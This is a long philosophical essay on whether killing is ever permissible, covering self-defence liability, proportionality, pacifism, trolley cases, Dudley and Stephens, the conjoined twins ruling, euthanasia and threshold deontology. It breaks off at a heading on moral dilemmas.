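David Clark argued in 2026 that Quong's account makes liability depend on the wrong kind of mistake, although it is an attractive explanation of why the two cases feel different. Suppose a demolition worker reasonably but wrongly believes that a building is empty. She has no false belief about anyone's rights, because she thinks nobody is there. Or suppose a man wrongly believes that he must kill a stranger to save a city. He accepts that the stranger has a right to life but thinks that saving the city outweighs it. Quong's account seems to imply that neither is liable, yet the man is about to kill someone needlessly, and it would be strange if the stranger wronged him by resisting.

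In a 2025 debate, Joseph Bowen and James Goodrich reject an assumption that all four accounts share, that a person is liable to defensive force only if he threatens somebody's rights. They think it is enough that he is about to act wrongly, all things considered. This would explain how someone torturing an animal could be liable even if animals have no rights. The proposal is plausible in the animal case, but it makes liability depend on a prior judgement about which acts are wrong, so it can't be the starting point for working out when killing is wrong.

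### People who are not liable

Three of the accounts imply that the falling woman keeps her right to life, though McMahan reports that most people would let the victim kill in a case like this. Quong argues that people may give their own lives extra weight, and he thinks this sometimes permits them to infringe the rights of someone who is not liable. On this view, the man in the well may use his ray gun, and the falling woman may also use one on him if she has it.

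Thomson had already criticised an earlier version of this idea. If I may kill an innocent person because *my* life is at stake, it is hard to see why I may not also kill a bystander to save myself. Her most gruesome example is a starving prisoner whose captors put a plump baby in his cell. The permission would also seem to cover defending only myself and people I care about, and she finds it unacceptable that nobody may defend a man because he is too boring for anyone to love. Quong adds further principles to protect bystanders, but according to the encyclopedia, such proposals still have surprising implications in many cases.

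These disputes matter less in the plain case. The man with the knife is to blame, is responsible, is about to violate the woman's right, and treats her as if she had none, so every account makes him liable. One need not know which account is correct to be sure that she may kill him.

### Killing to prevent a slap

Even if we amend the prohibition on killing to deal with the intruder case, by allowing self-defence against someone who is liable, it still has counterexamples. The encyclopedia describes a woman called Angela, who is about to slap Victoria for spilling tomato juice on her carpet. Victoria can prevent the slap only by killing Angela with a flamethrower. Angela is culpable and the threat is unjust, but Victoria obviously has to put up with the slap.

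The usual explanation is that people are liable only to a certain amount of harm, a limit called the requirement of proportionality. Angela has perhaps lost her right against a hard shove, but she still has her right to life. Thomson derives the requirement from the fact that some rights are more stringent than others. A person may kill to keep her life, eyes or legs, but not to keep her wallet or hat. Thomson leaves open whether a person may kill to save her left foot, and thinks the answer could depend on whether the attacker is at fault.

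McMahan thinks that fault generally matters, so that a fully culpable attacker is liable to more harm than one with a partial excuse. Quong disagrees. He compares a mugger who has no excuse with one who acts under mild pressure from others, and finds it hard to believe that the first mugger's victim may hit back harder. He may be right about these two muggers, who differ only a little in fault, but it is much less clear that a pedestrian may do as much harm to a careful driver as to a man who is trying to run her over.

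McMahan calls this limit "narrow" proportionality, because it applies only to people who are liable to some harm. Harm to anyone else has to pass a much stricter "wide" test. If a man can stop his attacker only with a grenade that will also injure a passer-by, the good he achieves must be great enough to justify infringing the passer-by's rights.

Necessity is a separate requirement. If a woman can stop a murderer equally well by breaking his arm, she may not kill him, although his death would be proportionate to the threat. In practice she has to consider how likely each option is to work. In the encyclopedia's example, killing him has a 90 per cent chance of saving her and breaking his arm only a 10 per cent chance, so killing him seems necessary. If breaking his arm had a 70 per cent chance, killing him might not be necessary.

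Necessity also does not always require doing the least harm. Suppose a man can escape an attacker either by pushing him off a ledge, which will break the attacker's leg, or by jumping off it and breaking his own arm. The man may push the attacker, even though a broken leg is worse than a broken arm. One explanation is that harm to the attacker counts for less because he is liable to it.

In The Philosophers' Magazine, Frowe uses a parachute case to ask whether a defender who uses unnecessary force wrongs the attacker. A murderer chases his victim to the edge of a cliff, not knowing that the victim has a gun and a parachute he is skilled at using. Most people agree that the victim ought to jump. If he shoots instead, "internalists" about liability say that he wrongs the murderer, because nobody can be liable to unnecessary harm. But then the murderer seems to have a right to shoot back, which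 is hard to accept since he started the attack. "Externalists" say that the victim acts wrongly but doesn't wrong the murderer, who has still lost his right to life. Frowe agrees with the externalists, but holds that an attacker is liable only to harm that could avert the threat. A murderer who has already given his victim a fatal dose of poison with no antidote is not liable to be killed, because killing him can't protect anyone.

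The externalist answer is less convincing when the attacker has made an honest mistake. If the innocent twin can save himself by stepping aside but kills the homeowner anyway, she surely has a complaint against him. Quong and Joanna Firth suggest that every attacker keeps a basic humanitarian right not to be seriously harmed when others can easily avoid it. This right would explain the homeowner's complaint, but it also implies that the murderer on the cliff has one.

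A defender can also make killing necessary by her own choices. Suppose she throws away her Taser as a murderer approaches, so that only her gun is left. In 2025 Jonas Haeg argued that this choice doesn't count against her if the attacker is culpable, but makes her defence harder to justify if he isn't. If the choice did count against a murderer's victim, he could benefit from her carelessness. Still, someone who throws the Taser away *because* she wants to shoot him seems to be looking for an excuse to kill.

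### The pacifist's denial

A strict pacifist would say that there is no exception for self-defence to refine. She can start from McMahan's own description of self-defence, in which killing an attacker normally means doing harm, rather than allowing it, and doing it intentionally. These are the reasons why killing a bystander to save oneself is so widely condemned, and the pacifist holds that the attacker's guilt doesn't change them. She can add that he still has his dignity, which criminals never lose according to the revised Catechism, though the Catechism itself allows self-defence.

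McMahan replies that the attacker has made it inevitable that somebody will suffer, and it is more just for the harm to fall on him than on an innocent person. The pacifist may answer that justice can't require her to become a killer. But most people, including many pacifists, would let the woman break the man's arm to save her life. If she may, he has lost his ordinary right not to have his arm broken. A pacifist who grants this accepts that attackers can be liable to harm, so she must explain why they can never be liable to death. She might point out that death is final and takes everything from a person, but the woman will lose just as much if the man kills her.

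A stricter pacifist would forbid breaking the arm as well. This is consistent, but very hard to believe when the victim is someone else. Augustine traced private self-defence to excessive self-love, but a passer-by who kills a man to stop him from stabbing a child is not acting out of self-love. Jewish law permits this killing as a case of stopping a pursuer. The pacifist has to say that the passer-by should let the child die if nothing gentler will work. Most people are more certain that he may save the child than of any premise about killing that implies he may not, and this is a good reason to reject the premise.

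The pacifist has a stronger argument when she says that people often misjudge danger, as the homeowner did when she was sure that she was facing a murderer. For this reason, Frowe argues against "stand your ground" laws, under which some American states don't require people to avoid a confrontation even when they easily could. A defender's belief, however reasonable, can't remove the rights of someone who poses no threat. This supports caution and strict laws, but it doesn't imply that killing is wrong when the threat is real and there is no other way to stop it.

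### Did the right ever cover the attacker?

If the attacker is liable, the woman doesn't violate his right to life by killing him. One explanation is that he had the right until he attacked her and then forfeited it. The other, which the encyclopedia attributes to Kaila Draper, is that the right was "specified" from the start and never protected anyone carrying out a murderous attack, so he had nothing to forfeit.

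Forfeiture fits how people usually talk about criminals, but it fits innocent threats badly. Thomson says the villainous truck driver has forfeited his right, but she asks only whether the drugged driver lacks his. The forfeiture view also has to explain how the man with the knife gets his right back if he drops the knife and surrenders. This is easy to explain if the right is a specified one, because the circumstances it excludes no longer hold.

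But the specified right is hard to state. If it is a right not to be killed "except when killing is permissible", it is as empty as the rule against wrongful killing and can't explain why the woman may shoot. A more informative version would have to mention unjust threats, responsibility or blame, necessity and proportionality. The explanation would then come from one of the accounts of liability, and the right would only restate its conclusion. The forfeiture view needs the same account to explain when people lose the right. The choice between the two views therefore makes little difference to which killings are permissible.

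On the specified view, a person could say that the right not to be killed has no exceptions, because it never covered the attacker. Self-defence is still a counterexample to the commandment in its plain sense, which forbids killing and doesn't mention rights.

It is harder to say whether there was still a pro tanto reason against killing him. His liability means that he has no claim against her, but there could be a reason not to kill him that doesn't depend on any claim. Arneson's example of the billion attackers suggests that there is. If each of them is liable, and there is no reason against killing someone who is liable, then it is hard to see how killing a billion of them could be wrong. David Rodin and Patrick Tomlin, whose book on proportionality came out in 2025, have suggested that the badness of killing remains even when the person is liable, and can outweigh the justification when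 enough people would die. Kerah Gordon-Solmon instead denies that every member of a large enough crowd is liable, in which case the example doesn't show that there is a reason against killing a single liable attacker. The first explanation seems simpler, because it doesn't make one man's right to life depend on how many others attack with him. If it is correct, the woman had some reason not to kill the man with the knife, but his attack gave her a much stronger reason to kill him.

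## May an innocent person ever be killed intentionally?

The woman may kill the man with the knife because he is attacking her. Someone who is attacking nobody and has committed no serious crime gives her no such reason, so the rule "never intentionally kill an innocent person" looks much easier to defend than "never kill". A counterexample to it must be a permissible killing in which the victim is innocent and the killer intends the death. Several famous cases fail at least one of these conditions.

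### The switch and the footbridge

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) compares a judge with a tram driver. Rioters will kill five hostages unless the judge produces a culprit for a certain crime. He doesn't know who did it, and he can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. The driver's tram is out of control and heading for five men, but he can steer it onto another track, where one man is working. In both cases, one man's death would save five people, yet Foot thinks the driver should obviously steer onto the other track, and that most people would be appalled at framing the innocent man.

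The driver doesn't break the rule against intentional killing, because he foresees the one man's death but doesn't intend it. If the man found a foothold on the tunnel wall and the tram missed him, the driver's plan would still have worked, and he wouldn't, as Foot puts it, leap off and "brain him with a crowbar". The judge does break the rule, because his plan fails unless the innocent man dies. If the rope snapped, he would have to kill the man some other way.

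In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) replaces the driver with a bystander who can turn the trolley by throwing a switch, and thinks he may throw it. She then imagines someone on a footbridge over the track, next to a very fat man. The only way to stop the trolley is to push the man into its path. Everybody she asked said this would be wrong, though it too would kill one person and save five.

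The bystander at the switch kills without intending to, so his case refutes "never kill" but not the narrower rule against intentionally killing an innocent person. On the footbridge, the fat man's body is what stops the trolley. The pusher could say, like the man who uses a bystander as a shield, that he needs only the body. Foot makes fun of such excuses by imagining explorers who dynamite a man blocking their way and explain that they only wanted "to blow him into small pieces". If the excuse fails, the push is an intentional killing, and the rule forbids it, as nearly everyone does. The narrower rule therefore fits both cases rather well, though they look like trouble for any simple rule.

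Thomson's "loop" case fits it less well. The side track curves back to the five, and the trolley would hit them from the other side if the one workman weren't heavy enough to stop it. The bystander therefore needs the trolley to hit him, just as the pusher does on the footbridge. Thomson thinks that an extra bit of track can't make a major moral difference, so the bystander may still throw the switch. If she is right, this is a counterexample. But someone who is surer that pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong could conclude that turning the trolley is also wrong when the track loops. Thomson herself decided in 2008 that the bystander may not turn it even in the original case, and verdicts that shift like this are a weak basis for rejecting a rule.

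Neither philosopher thinks that intention explains the difference between the cases. Foot imagines a hospital that can save five patients by making a gas, but the process would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth, whom nobody can move. His death would be a side effect, yet making the gas seems wrong. Foot thinks this is because the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as possible, whereas the judge and the hospital would be injuring one person to help others.

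The bystander is a problem for this explanation, because he injures nobody if he walks away. Thomson suggests that he may turn the trolley because doing so redirects an existing danger onto fewer people and doesn't in itself infringe anyone's rights, whereas toppling a man off a bridge does. She admits that it isn't clear to her why redirecting a danger should be exempt.

The rule covers only intended deaths, so the gas case doesn't refute it. But the case means that a person could obey the rule and still kill people wrongly.

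### Victims who will die anyway

The story behind the joke about dynamite is a better candidate for a counterexample. A fat man leading a party of potholers gets stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping the others behind him as floodwater rises. They could blast him out with a stick of dynamite. In one version his head is inside the cave, so he will drown with the others if they do nothing. Foot thinks it is reasonable to save the people who can still live. The rule forbids the explosion even in this case, which she calls "a great objection" to it.

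This is a hard case for the rule because obeying it saves nobody. Killing the man takes a few minutes of life from him, while sparing him means the others die too. Still, the fact that he will die anyway can't be enough to justify killing him. Most people would be horrified if a surgeon cut out the heart of a patient with an hour to live, even if the heart saved somebody else. Courts in three well-known cases have disagreed about how much weight to give this argument.

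### Dudley and Stephens

In July 1884 a storm wrecked an English yacht 1,600 miles from the Cape of Good Hope. According to the jury's findings in *Regina v. Dudley and Stephens*, three men and a boy of seventeen or eighteen, Richard Parker, got into an open boat with two tins of turnips and no water. They caught a turtle on the fourth day and finished it on the twelfth. By the eighteenth day they had gone seven days without food and five without water. Dudley proposed drawing lots to decide who should die, but one of the men, Brooks, refused. On the twentieth day Dudley, with Stephens's agreement, cut Parker's throat. Parker was lying in the bottom of the boat, weak from drinking seawater, and nobody had asked for his consent. The three men fed on his body for four days, until a passing ship rescued them.

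The jury found that the men would probably have died without this food, and that Parker would probably have died first. Lord Coleridge and his fellow judges still held that the killing was murder. Coleridge said that a ship might have come the next day, or never, and that in either case the killing would have achieved nothing. He also asked who was to judge such a necessity, and "By what measure is the comparative value of lives to be measured?" The men had chosen Parker, the weakest, though the jury found no greater necessity for killing him than for killing one of them. Coleridge added that preserving one's own life is not always the highest duty, since soldiers and ships' captains sometimes have a duty to die.

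If the men had somehow known that no ship was coming, the objection about the uncertainty of rescue would not apply, and a fair lottery would have answered the complaint that they picked on the weakest. Foot thinks that if the certainty were absolute it would seem better to save one person than none, though she would respect anyone who refused to take part. Coleridge's argument about the duty to die would still apply even with certainty and a fair lottery. He relied on Sir Matthew Hale, the seventeenth-century judge, who wrote that a man whose attacker threatens to kill him unless he kills somebody else "ought rather to die himself than kill an innocent".

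The court sentenced both men to death, but the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison. Coleridge had said that judges must sometimes set standards they could not meet themselves, and leave mercy to the sovereign. So the killing still counted as murder, even though the men were spared the usual punishment. Their terrible suffering is a good excuse, but an excuse makes a person less blameworthy without making the act right, so their suffering doesn't make the case a counterexample to the prohibition on killing.

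### Whose blood is redder?

Jewish law has a rule very like Hale's. In the Talmud, a man tells Rava that the ruler of his town has ordered him to kill someone or be killed. Rava tells him to die rather than kill, and asks who says that his blood is redder than the other man's. One person will die either way, and the man has no reason to think his own life is worth more, so he cannot justify murder.

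Rava's question works only when the same number of lives is at stake on each side. An early rabbinic text considers a group of travellers whose attackers demand one of them to kill and threaten to kill them all if they refuse. The travellers must all die rather than choose someone to hand over. If the attackers name a particular person, the group may surrender him, though the rabbis disagreed about whether he must also have committed a capital crime. Later commentators noticed that Rava's question can't explain why the travellers may not choose someone themselves. The person they chose might have redder blood than the others, but he would die either way. The ruling makes more sense if the rabbis thought that choosing an innocent person for death was wrong in itself, regardless of how many lives it saved.

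### The conjoined twins

The English Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in September 2000, in *In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)* (2001). Jodie and Mary, as the court called them, were newborn twins joined at the pelvis. Mary's heart and lungs hardly worked, and she was alive only because Jodie's heart pumped blood through both of them. The doctors expected the strain to kill Jodie, and therefore Mary, within three to six months or perhaps a little longer. If they separated the twins, Jodie would probably live a fairly normal life, but Mary would die within minutes. The parents, who were devout Catholics, refused to consent to killing one daughter to save the other, so the hospital asked the court for permission to operate.

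The first judge to hear the case had compared the operation to withdrawing life support. The Court of Appeal rejected the comparison because surgeons would be cutting into Mary's body. All three appeal judges still allowed the operation, each for a different reason.

Lord Justice Ward thought the doctors would be defending Jodie. He wrote that "Mary is killing Jodie" and compared the case to shooting a six-year-old boy who was firing at everyone in a school playground. On this view, Mary is an innocent threat, like Nozick's falling woman, and most accounts of liability imply that such a person keeps her right to life. The other two judges did not accept the comparison.

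Lord Justice Robert Walker held that Mary's death would not be the purpose of the operation, and that she would die because her own body could not keep her alive. Lord Justice Brooke relied on necessity, which *Dudley and Stephens* had seemed to exclude as a defence to murder. *My Talk about the Conjoined Twins case* (Brooke, 2015) explains that he thought Coleridge's question about who should choose the victim lost its force here, because Mary was "self-designated for a very early death". He then applied an old test that requires an act to prevent an inevitable and irreparable evil, to do no more than is reasonably necessary, and to inflict no disproportionate harm.

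Whether the case is a counterexample depends on what "intentionally" means. English law counts a death as intended if it is virtually certain and the killer knows this. Brooke mentions the example of a man who blows up an aircraft in flight for the insurance on its cargo, and who is guilty of murder even though he gains nothing from the crew's deaths. In this sense, the surgeons would intend Mary's death. But the bystander at the switch would also intend the workman's death, so anyone who uses the legal sense has to condemn throwing the switch.

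In the stricter sense, the surgeons didn't intend Mary to die. They needed to separate her from Jodie, and after cutting the shared artery they did what they could to keep her alive. The operation then wouldn't break the rule, but neither would the man with the insurance policy, who is plainly a murderer. Defenders of the rule can accept this as long as they have another rule for people who cause deaths they don't intend.

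People who believed in the sanctity of life disagreed about the operation. The Catholic Archbishop of Westminster told the Court of Appeal that saving one person by "a lethal assault on another" was a grave injustice. Walker remarked that the Archbishop's submissions didn't mention double effect, though it is an important part of the Catholic tradition. In a similar case in Philadelphia in 1977, religious Jewish parents agreed to an operation after consulting rabbis. Moshe's *Conjoined Twins* quotes Rabbi M. Halperin, a physician, as saying that Jewish law made separating Jodie and Mary obligatory, although it would not accept all of the English court's arguments.

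To keep the decision from becoming a general permission to kill the dying, Ward limited it to cases where one person's continued existence will soon kill another, nobody can save the second without the first dying, and only the second could ever live independently. The potholer nearly fits this description, but Parker doesn't, since he was no danger to the men in the boat. Wheeler (2019), in *Separating conjoined twins*, doubts that surgeons could still rely on the ruling, and suggests that if conjoined people value being joined, courts might prefer to wait until the children can choose. Waiting would not have helped Jodie. In 2014, aged fourteen, she was healthy and hoped to become a doctor.

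### The hijacked aircraft

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked plane if the hijackers meant to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop them. Six frequent flyers challenged the law. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared the law void, partly because the constitution did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons for this purpose, and partly because shooting down the plane would have killed innocent passengers.

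The court held that a state that shoots down innocent passengers treats them as "mere objects" of an operation to save other people. It rejected the argument that the passengers are doomed anyway, because a person's dignity doesn't depend on how long he has left to live. It called the idea that people consent to this by boarding a plane a preposterous fiction, and was equally scornful of the suggestion that the passengers have become part of the weapon. It also thought officials on the ground would rarely know enough about what was happening on the plane. Pilots' and cabin crews' associations told the judges that the situation on board can change within seconds, and that a minister would be acting on suspicion.

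This reasoning does not protect the hijackers. The court said that shooting down a plane with only attackers on board respects them as responsible for their actions, since they can end the danger at any time by giving up. This argument is close to the liability justification for self-defence.

The court's claim that the state would be killing the passengers "as a means to save others" seems doubtful. Thomson offers a simple test of whether someone uses a person to save five others, though she thinks it too simple because of the loop case. Under this test, the person is used if the rescue would have been impossible had they vanished just beforehand. The footbridge rescue would have been impossible, but shooting down the plane would work just as well if every passenger vanished. The passengers' deaths therefore look like a side effect, and the ruling goes further than the rule against intentional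 killing.

If the passengers will certainly die within minutes, and thousands of people in a stadium will die with them unless the air force shoots the plane down, it is hard to believe that shooting is wrong. The court's worry about uncertainty is a good reason not to write permission to shoot into law, but it has less force in an imagined case where everyone knows the facts. The judges did not decide whether someone who gave the order anyway would be guilty of a crime, or whether citizens might have a duty to give up their lives if an attack threatened to destroy the state.

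### When the victim asks to die

The passengers did not actually consent to being killed, but some people do. In voluntary euthanasia, a doctor kills a patient who asks to die, usually because of an illness that causes great suffering. The patient is innocent and the doctor intends the death, so if voluntary euthanasia is ever permissible, the rule as it stands is false.

The main argument for its permissibility is about rights.

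1. Killing a person wrongs him because he has a right that others not kill him.
2. A person can waive a right, as a boxer waives his right not to be punched and a patient waives her right not to be cut open.
3. So killing a competent adult who freely asks for it doesn't wrong him.
4. If death would also be better for him than the life he has left, and it wrongs nobody else, there is no remaining reason strong enough to make it wrong.

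The fourth step matters because consent alone is not enough to justify killing someone. If a healthy young man's girlfriend leaves him and the next day he sincerely asks a friend to kill him, the friend should refuse.

Opponents usually attack the second step. The *Catechism* teaches that people are "stewards, not owners" of the life God has given them, so a patient has no power to authorise his own death. John Locke also thought that human beings belong to God. David Hume replied that if only God may decide when a life ends, it would also be wrong to save a life, or even to step aside from a falling stone. Defenders of stewardship can answer that looking after something includes protecting it but not destroying it. This is reasonable, but it persuades only people who already believe that someone else owns their lives.

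There is also a secular version of this argument. Most people think that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, so perhaps people can't give away their right to life either. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that this confuses giving up a right with choosing not to insist on it. A slave has lost control over his whole future, whereas a patient who asks to die, and may change his mind until the last moment, is exercising control over his life. The distinction seems right, though it leaves the practical worry that ill people may ask to die because they feel they are a burden.

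English law has distinguished killing patients from letting them die, even when they cannot consent. In 1993 judges allowed doctors to stop feeding Anthony Bland, who had been permanently unconscious since a crush at a football stadium, although a lethal injection would have been murder. One of the judges, Lord Browne-Wilkinson, said he found it difficult to give a moral reason for the difference. The Archbishop of Westminster agreed that the method doesn't matter, but he concluded that aiming at an innocent person's death is just as wrong when one does it by failing to act.

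If the argument from consent succeeds, the prohibition can easily be changed to "never intentionally kill an innocent person against his will" or, to protect people who can't express a will, "without his consent". Cases in which the victim has not agreed to anything are harder.

### The case for an absolute rule

In 1958 Anscombe wrote that anyone who considers it an open question whether to have an innocent man executed "shows a corrupt mind", and that she did not want to argue with such a person. Her remark expresses absolutism, the view that some kinds of act are wrong whatever the consequences, but gives an opponent no reason to accept it.

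The legal philosopher John Finnis argues in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980) that an innocent person may never be killed intentionally. He holds that life is a basic good, like knowledge and friendship, and that basic goods have no common measure. If so, it makes no sense to say that five lives outweigh one. A person who kills one to save five is choosing to destroy a basic good and can't justify it by claiming to produce a greater amount of good. The *Catechism* reaches a similar conclusion from the principle that one may not do evil so that good may result.

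Finnis's argument seems to prove too much. If five lives can't outweigh one, then a rescuer who can reach either five drowning people or one apparently has no stronger reason to save the five. Most people think he does. Foot agreed with them, and said that a doctor with a scarce drug must give it to five patients who each need a fifth of it, not to one who needs it all. Anscombe replied that if the doctor gives it all to the one, none of the five can complain, because none of them had a claim to the drug and it was not wasted. She accepted that "they are more" is a good reason to help the five, but denied that a person acts badly if he doesn't act on it. Her position is consistent, but it is hard to accept if the doctor could have saved five hundred.

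Absolutists also need to explain why refusing to kill isn't just another way of causing deaths. They can't answer that omissions never matter, because a man who starves his child to death is a murderer. The Archbishop's principle forbids this because the man aims at the death. But the judge who refuses to hang an innocent man doesn't aim at the deaths of the hostages. The rioters aim at those deaths and do the killing. Foot, who was not an absolutist, saw an important advantage in distinguishing what people do from what they allow. Without such a distinction, a murderer could make it anyone's duty to kill one innocent person by credibly threatening to kill two otherwise.

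Critics reply that the refusal is selfish, because the judge preserves his own innocence while five people die. *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability* (2020) takes this charge seriously and advises defenders of such prohibitions not to base them on the special value of one's own innocence. As its title suggests, it would base them on what each person is accountable for. This seems the better approach. The judge can say that his concern is for the man he would have to hang, and to whom he would have to answer, rather than for his own record.

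The critics can then ask about the other victims. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim*, an essay on the website LessWrong, objects that the difference between doing and allowing isn't important in the right way to the people who could be harmed. If the judge merely allows the hostages to be killed, they die all the same. Suppose six people know that one of them will be on the footbridge and five on the track, but not who will be where. Each has a five in six chance of dying if nobody pushes, and a one in six chance if someone does. All of them would have a strong reason to agree to the push beforehand.

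This is a powerful argument, but the six people made no such agreement. The man already knows that he is the one on the footbridge. The fact that he would have agreed doesn't amount to consent, and neither does boarding a plane. He can reasonably say that his body is not available for other people's purposes, even good ones. It is less clear that he can say this if the trolley is about to kill a million people. Anscombe knew that opponents would ask whether she would let a million people suffer a disaster rather than boil one baby, and she thought it disgraceful even to argue this way. But the question is fair, and the absolutist's answer is extremely hard to believe.

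### Thresholds

Many philosophers try to accept the verdict on the footbridge but not the one on the million. Their view, called threshold or moderate deontology, is that the prohibition rules out killing an innocent person for ordinary gains but can be overridden when enough is at stake. In the examples Christa Johnson uses to show its appeal, Leona may not kill a healthy person to save five dying patients, but Janik may kill one innocent bystander if that is the only way to save millions.

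Larry Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) is the best-known attack on this view. Suppose that a bomb threatens a town, and the only way to stop it is to kill an innocent person. If saving 1,000 lives justifies the killing and saving 999 does not, why does the thousandth life make the difference when the others didn't? And why is the threshold 1,000, rather than 900 or 2,000?

The results are stranger near the threshold of 1,000 people. If 999 people are in danger, someone who wants to save them could drag one more person into the town. The killing would then be permissible, and everybody in the town would survive, including the person he dragged in. If 1,000 people are in danger and a passing driver kindly takes one of them to safety, the killing becomes forbidden and the other 999 will die.

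One reply is that the threshold is vague. No exact number of grains makes a heap, yet some collections of grains are clearly heaps and others clearly aren't. Likewise, five lives are clearly too few and a million clearly enough, even if nobody can say where the change happens. This explains why we can't name the number, but not why there should be any change at all. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* rejects the same reply in a related debate about how much of some property a being needs before it matters morally. It argues that crossing such a threshold makes a moderate rather than a radical difference.

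A similar answer works quite well for killing. In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Hurd (2018) reports Alexander's complaint that thresholds are alien additions meant to rescue deontology from counterexamples, and says that whether he is right depends on a more basic issue for the theory. Much does depend on how the prohibition works. If it excludes all thought about consequences, it is hard to see why they should suddenly count at a threshold of 1,000. But if it is a very strong pro tanto reason against killing, consequences counted all along, and the threshold is the point at which they outweigh that reason.

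Suppose the reason against killing one innocent person is as strong as the reason to save 999 and a half lives. With 999 people in danger, the reason against killing is slightly stronger, and with 1,000 it is slightly weaker. The thousandth life counts for as much as each of the others and tips the balance only because it comes last. Someone who kills to save 999 makes only a small mistake, so the difference between 999 and 1,000 is much less dramatic than it first appeared.

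The person who drags in a thousandth victim is also easier to deal with. He puts somebody in danger without consent, which is wrong, and he resembles someone who throws away her Taser so that she will have to defend herself with her gun. A defender of thresholds can deny that people may create an emergency to gain permission to kill. The kind driver is a harder case, because she does nothing wrong and her rescue still leads to 999 deaths. The defender of thresholds probably has to accept this odd result, but can add that when the reasons are so nearly balanced, neither choice would be a terrible mistake.

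The number 999 and a half was invented, and nobody knows how to find the real threshold this defence needs, or whether there is one. Any plausible threshold also has to depend on what the victim loses as well as on how many people survive, which makes it even harder to state. The potholers may be few, and the surgeons in Manchester saved just one child, so if either killing was permissible, that was partly because the victim had so little time left to live. But we should expect this difficulty if the prohibition is one weighty reason among others, and Ross never claimed that there was a formula for weighing them.

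### The rule as a summary

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, think this view is still too complicated. To them, "never intentionally kill an innocent person" is a useful summary of experience, because such killings nearly always do far more harm than good, and people who think they have found an exception are usually wrong. When a killing would produce the best result, the rule doesn't apply. Other things being equal, killing one person is then justified if it saves about two lives, so consequentialists don't have to explain why it would become permissible at a thousand lives but not at 999.

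This view gives natural answers in the cases of the switch and the man in the cave. It can also explain some of the horror people feel at killing innocents, since a society where judges framed people to calm rioters would be frightening to live in. But Thomson's surgeon case is a problem for it. A surgeon has five patients who need organs, and a healthy young man who has come in for a check-up is a perfect match for all five. The surgeon asks whether he will give up his life for them, and he refuses.

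A consequentialist will point out that if surgeons did this, people would stop going to hospital. But if nobody would ever find out, there would be no such bad effects, and the theory implies that the surgeon should operate. The Australian utilitarian J. J. C. Smart acknowledged this kind of result in the case of the framed man, and admitted that he was not happy about it. Other consequentialists say that our feelings developed in a world where such secrets come out, so we shouldn't trust those feelings when we imagine a secret that never will.

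That may explain some of the feeling, but the young man's complaint is that the surgeon proposes to kill him after he has refused, not that fewer people will go to hospitals. His refusal seems to matter even if no one else ever hears of it, and a theory on which it matters only for its effects leaves out the most obvious thing wrong with the operation. Someone who is sure that the surgeon may not kill him to save five people, and that Janik may kill one person to save millions, has good reason to prefer the threshold view to both of its rivals, even though it is unclear exactly where the threshold lies. On that view, the prohibition on intentionally killing the innocent is false as a universal rule, though very few people will ever face an exception.

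## What happens when two duties without exceptions conflict?

Some people reject thresholds and hold that nobody may ever intentionally kill an innocent person. They may think other duties are absolute too, such as the duty to protect one's children or to tell the truth. But someone with several absolute duties may be unable to obey them all. Suppose a gunman orders a father to shoot an innocent stranger, and will shoot the father's young daughter if he refuses. If neither the duty to protect his daughter nor the duty not to kill the stranger has exceptions, the father will do wrong whatever he does.

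### How the contradiction arises

The father is in a terrible position, but so far there is no contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* points out that even "he ought to do it" and "he ought not to do it" are not strictly contradictory. The contradictory of "he ought to do it" is "it is not true that he ought to do it", which is weaker than "he ought not to do it".

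To get a contradiction we need two more assumptions, which most people accept without thinking about them. One is that "ought" implies "can", so that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The other is the agglomeration principle, which says that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. If "ought" means what the father ought to do all things considered, the argument runs as follows:

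1. The father ought to protect his daughter.
2. He ought to spare the stranger.
3. He can't both protect his daughter and spare the stranger.
4. By the agglomeration principle, he ought to protect his daughter and spare the stranger.
5. Since "ought" implies "can", he can protect his daughter and spare the stranger.

The last line contradicts the third, so at least one of the assumptions is false.

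The British philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the agglomeration principle in an influential 1965 essay, but we rely on it whenever we plan a day. If a woman ought to visit her mother this afternoon and ought to pay her rent this afternoon, she concludes that she ought to arrange the afternoon so that she does both. Without the principle, she couldn't draw that conclusion from the two duties alone.

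Other philosophers, including E. J. Lemmon, gave up the claim that "ought" implies "can". This has some appeal when a man has gambled away the money he owes, since we may want to say that he still ought to repay it. It is less appealing in the father's case, because he did nothing to cause his situation. We would have to say that he does wrong by failing to do something that nobody in his place could have done.

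Giving up one of these principles is not enough, because a second argument uses neither of them. If the father ought to protect his daughter and can do so only by killing the stranger, then it seems that he ought to kill the stranger. But he also ought not to kill the stranger, which contradicts the principle that no act can be both required and forbidden. Lemmon himself thought that a logic of "ought" without this principle would contain only truisms and paradoxes.

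Defenders of dilemmas therefore often deny that a duty extends to whatever it unavoidably involves. They can point out that someone can help a robbery victim only if there has been a robbery, though nobody had a duty to rob him. This is a fair objection to the general principle, but the robbery is over and the helper has no control over it. It is much harder to tell the father that his duty to protect his daughter doesn't give him a duty to do the only thing that would protect her.

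The American philosopher Ruth Marcus argued that rules which conflict in this way can still be consistent. She defined a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in every circumstance. The father's two duties are consistent by this definition, because they wouldn't conflict in a world without gunmen. But this doesn't help the father, or a defence lawyer whose client commits perjury, and whose duty to keep the client's secrets then conflicts with the duty to be candid with the court.

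The remaining way out is to deny that the father has both duties. One could rank them, so that the duty not to kill always takes priority over the duty to protect. That ranking is believable, but many others are not. Keeping a promise can't always take priority over preventing harm, or the other way round, because some promises are trivial and so are some harms. Ranking also doesn't help when the same duty is on both sides. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp tells a mother to choose which of her two children will die, and says that both will die if she refuses. She has the same duty to each child.

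### The murderer at the door

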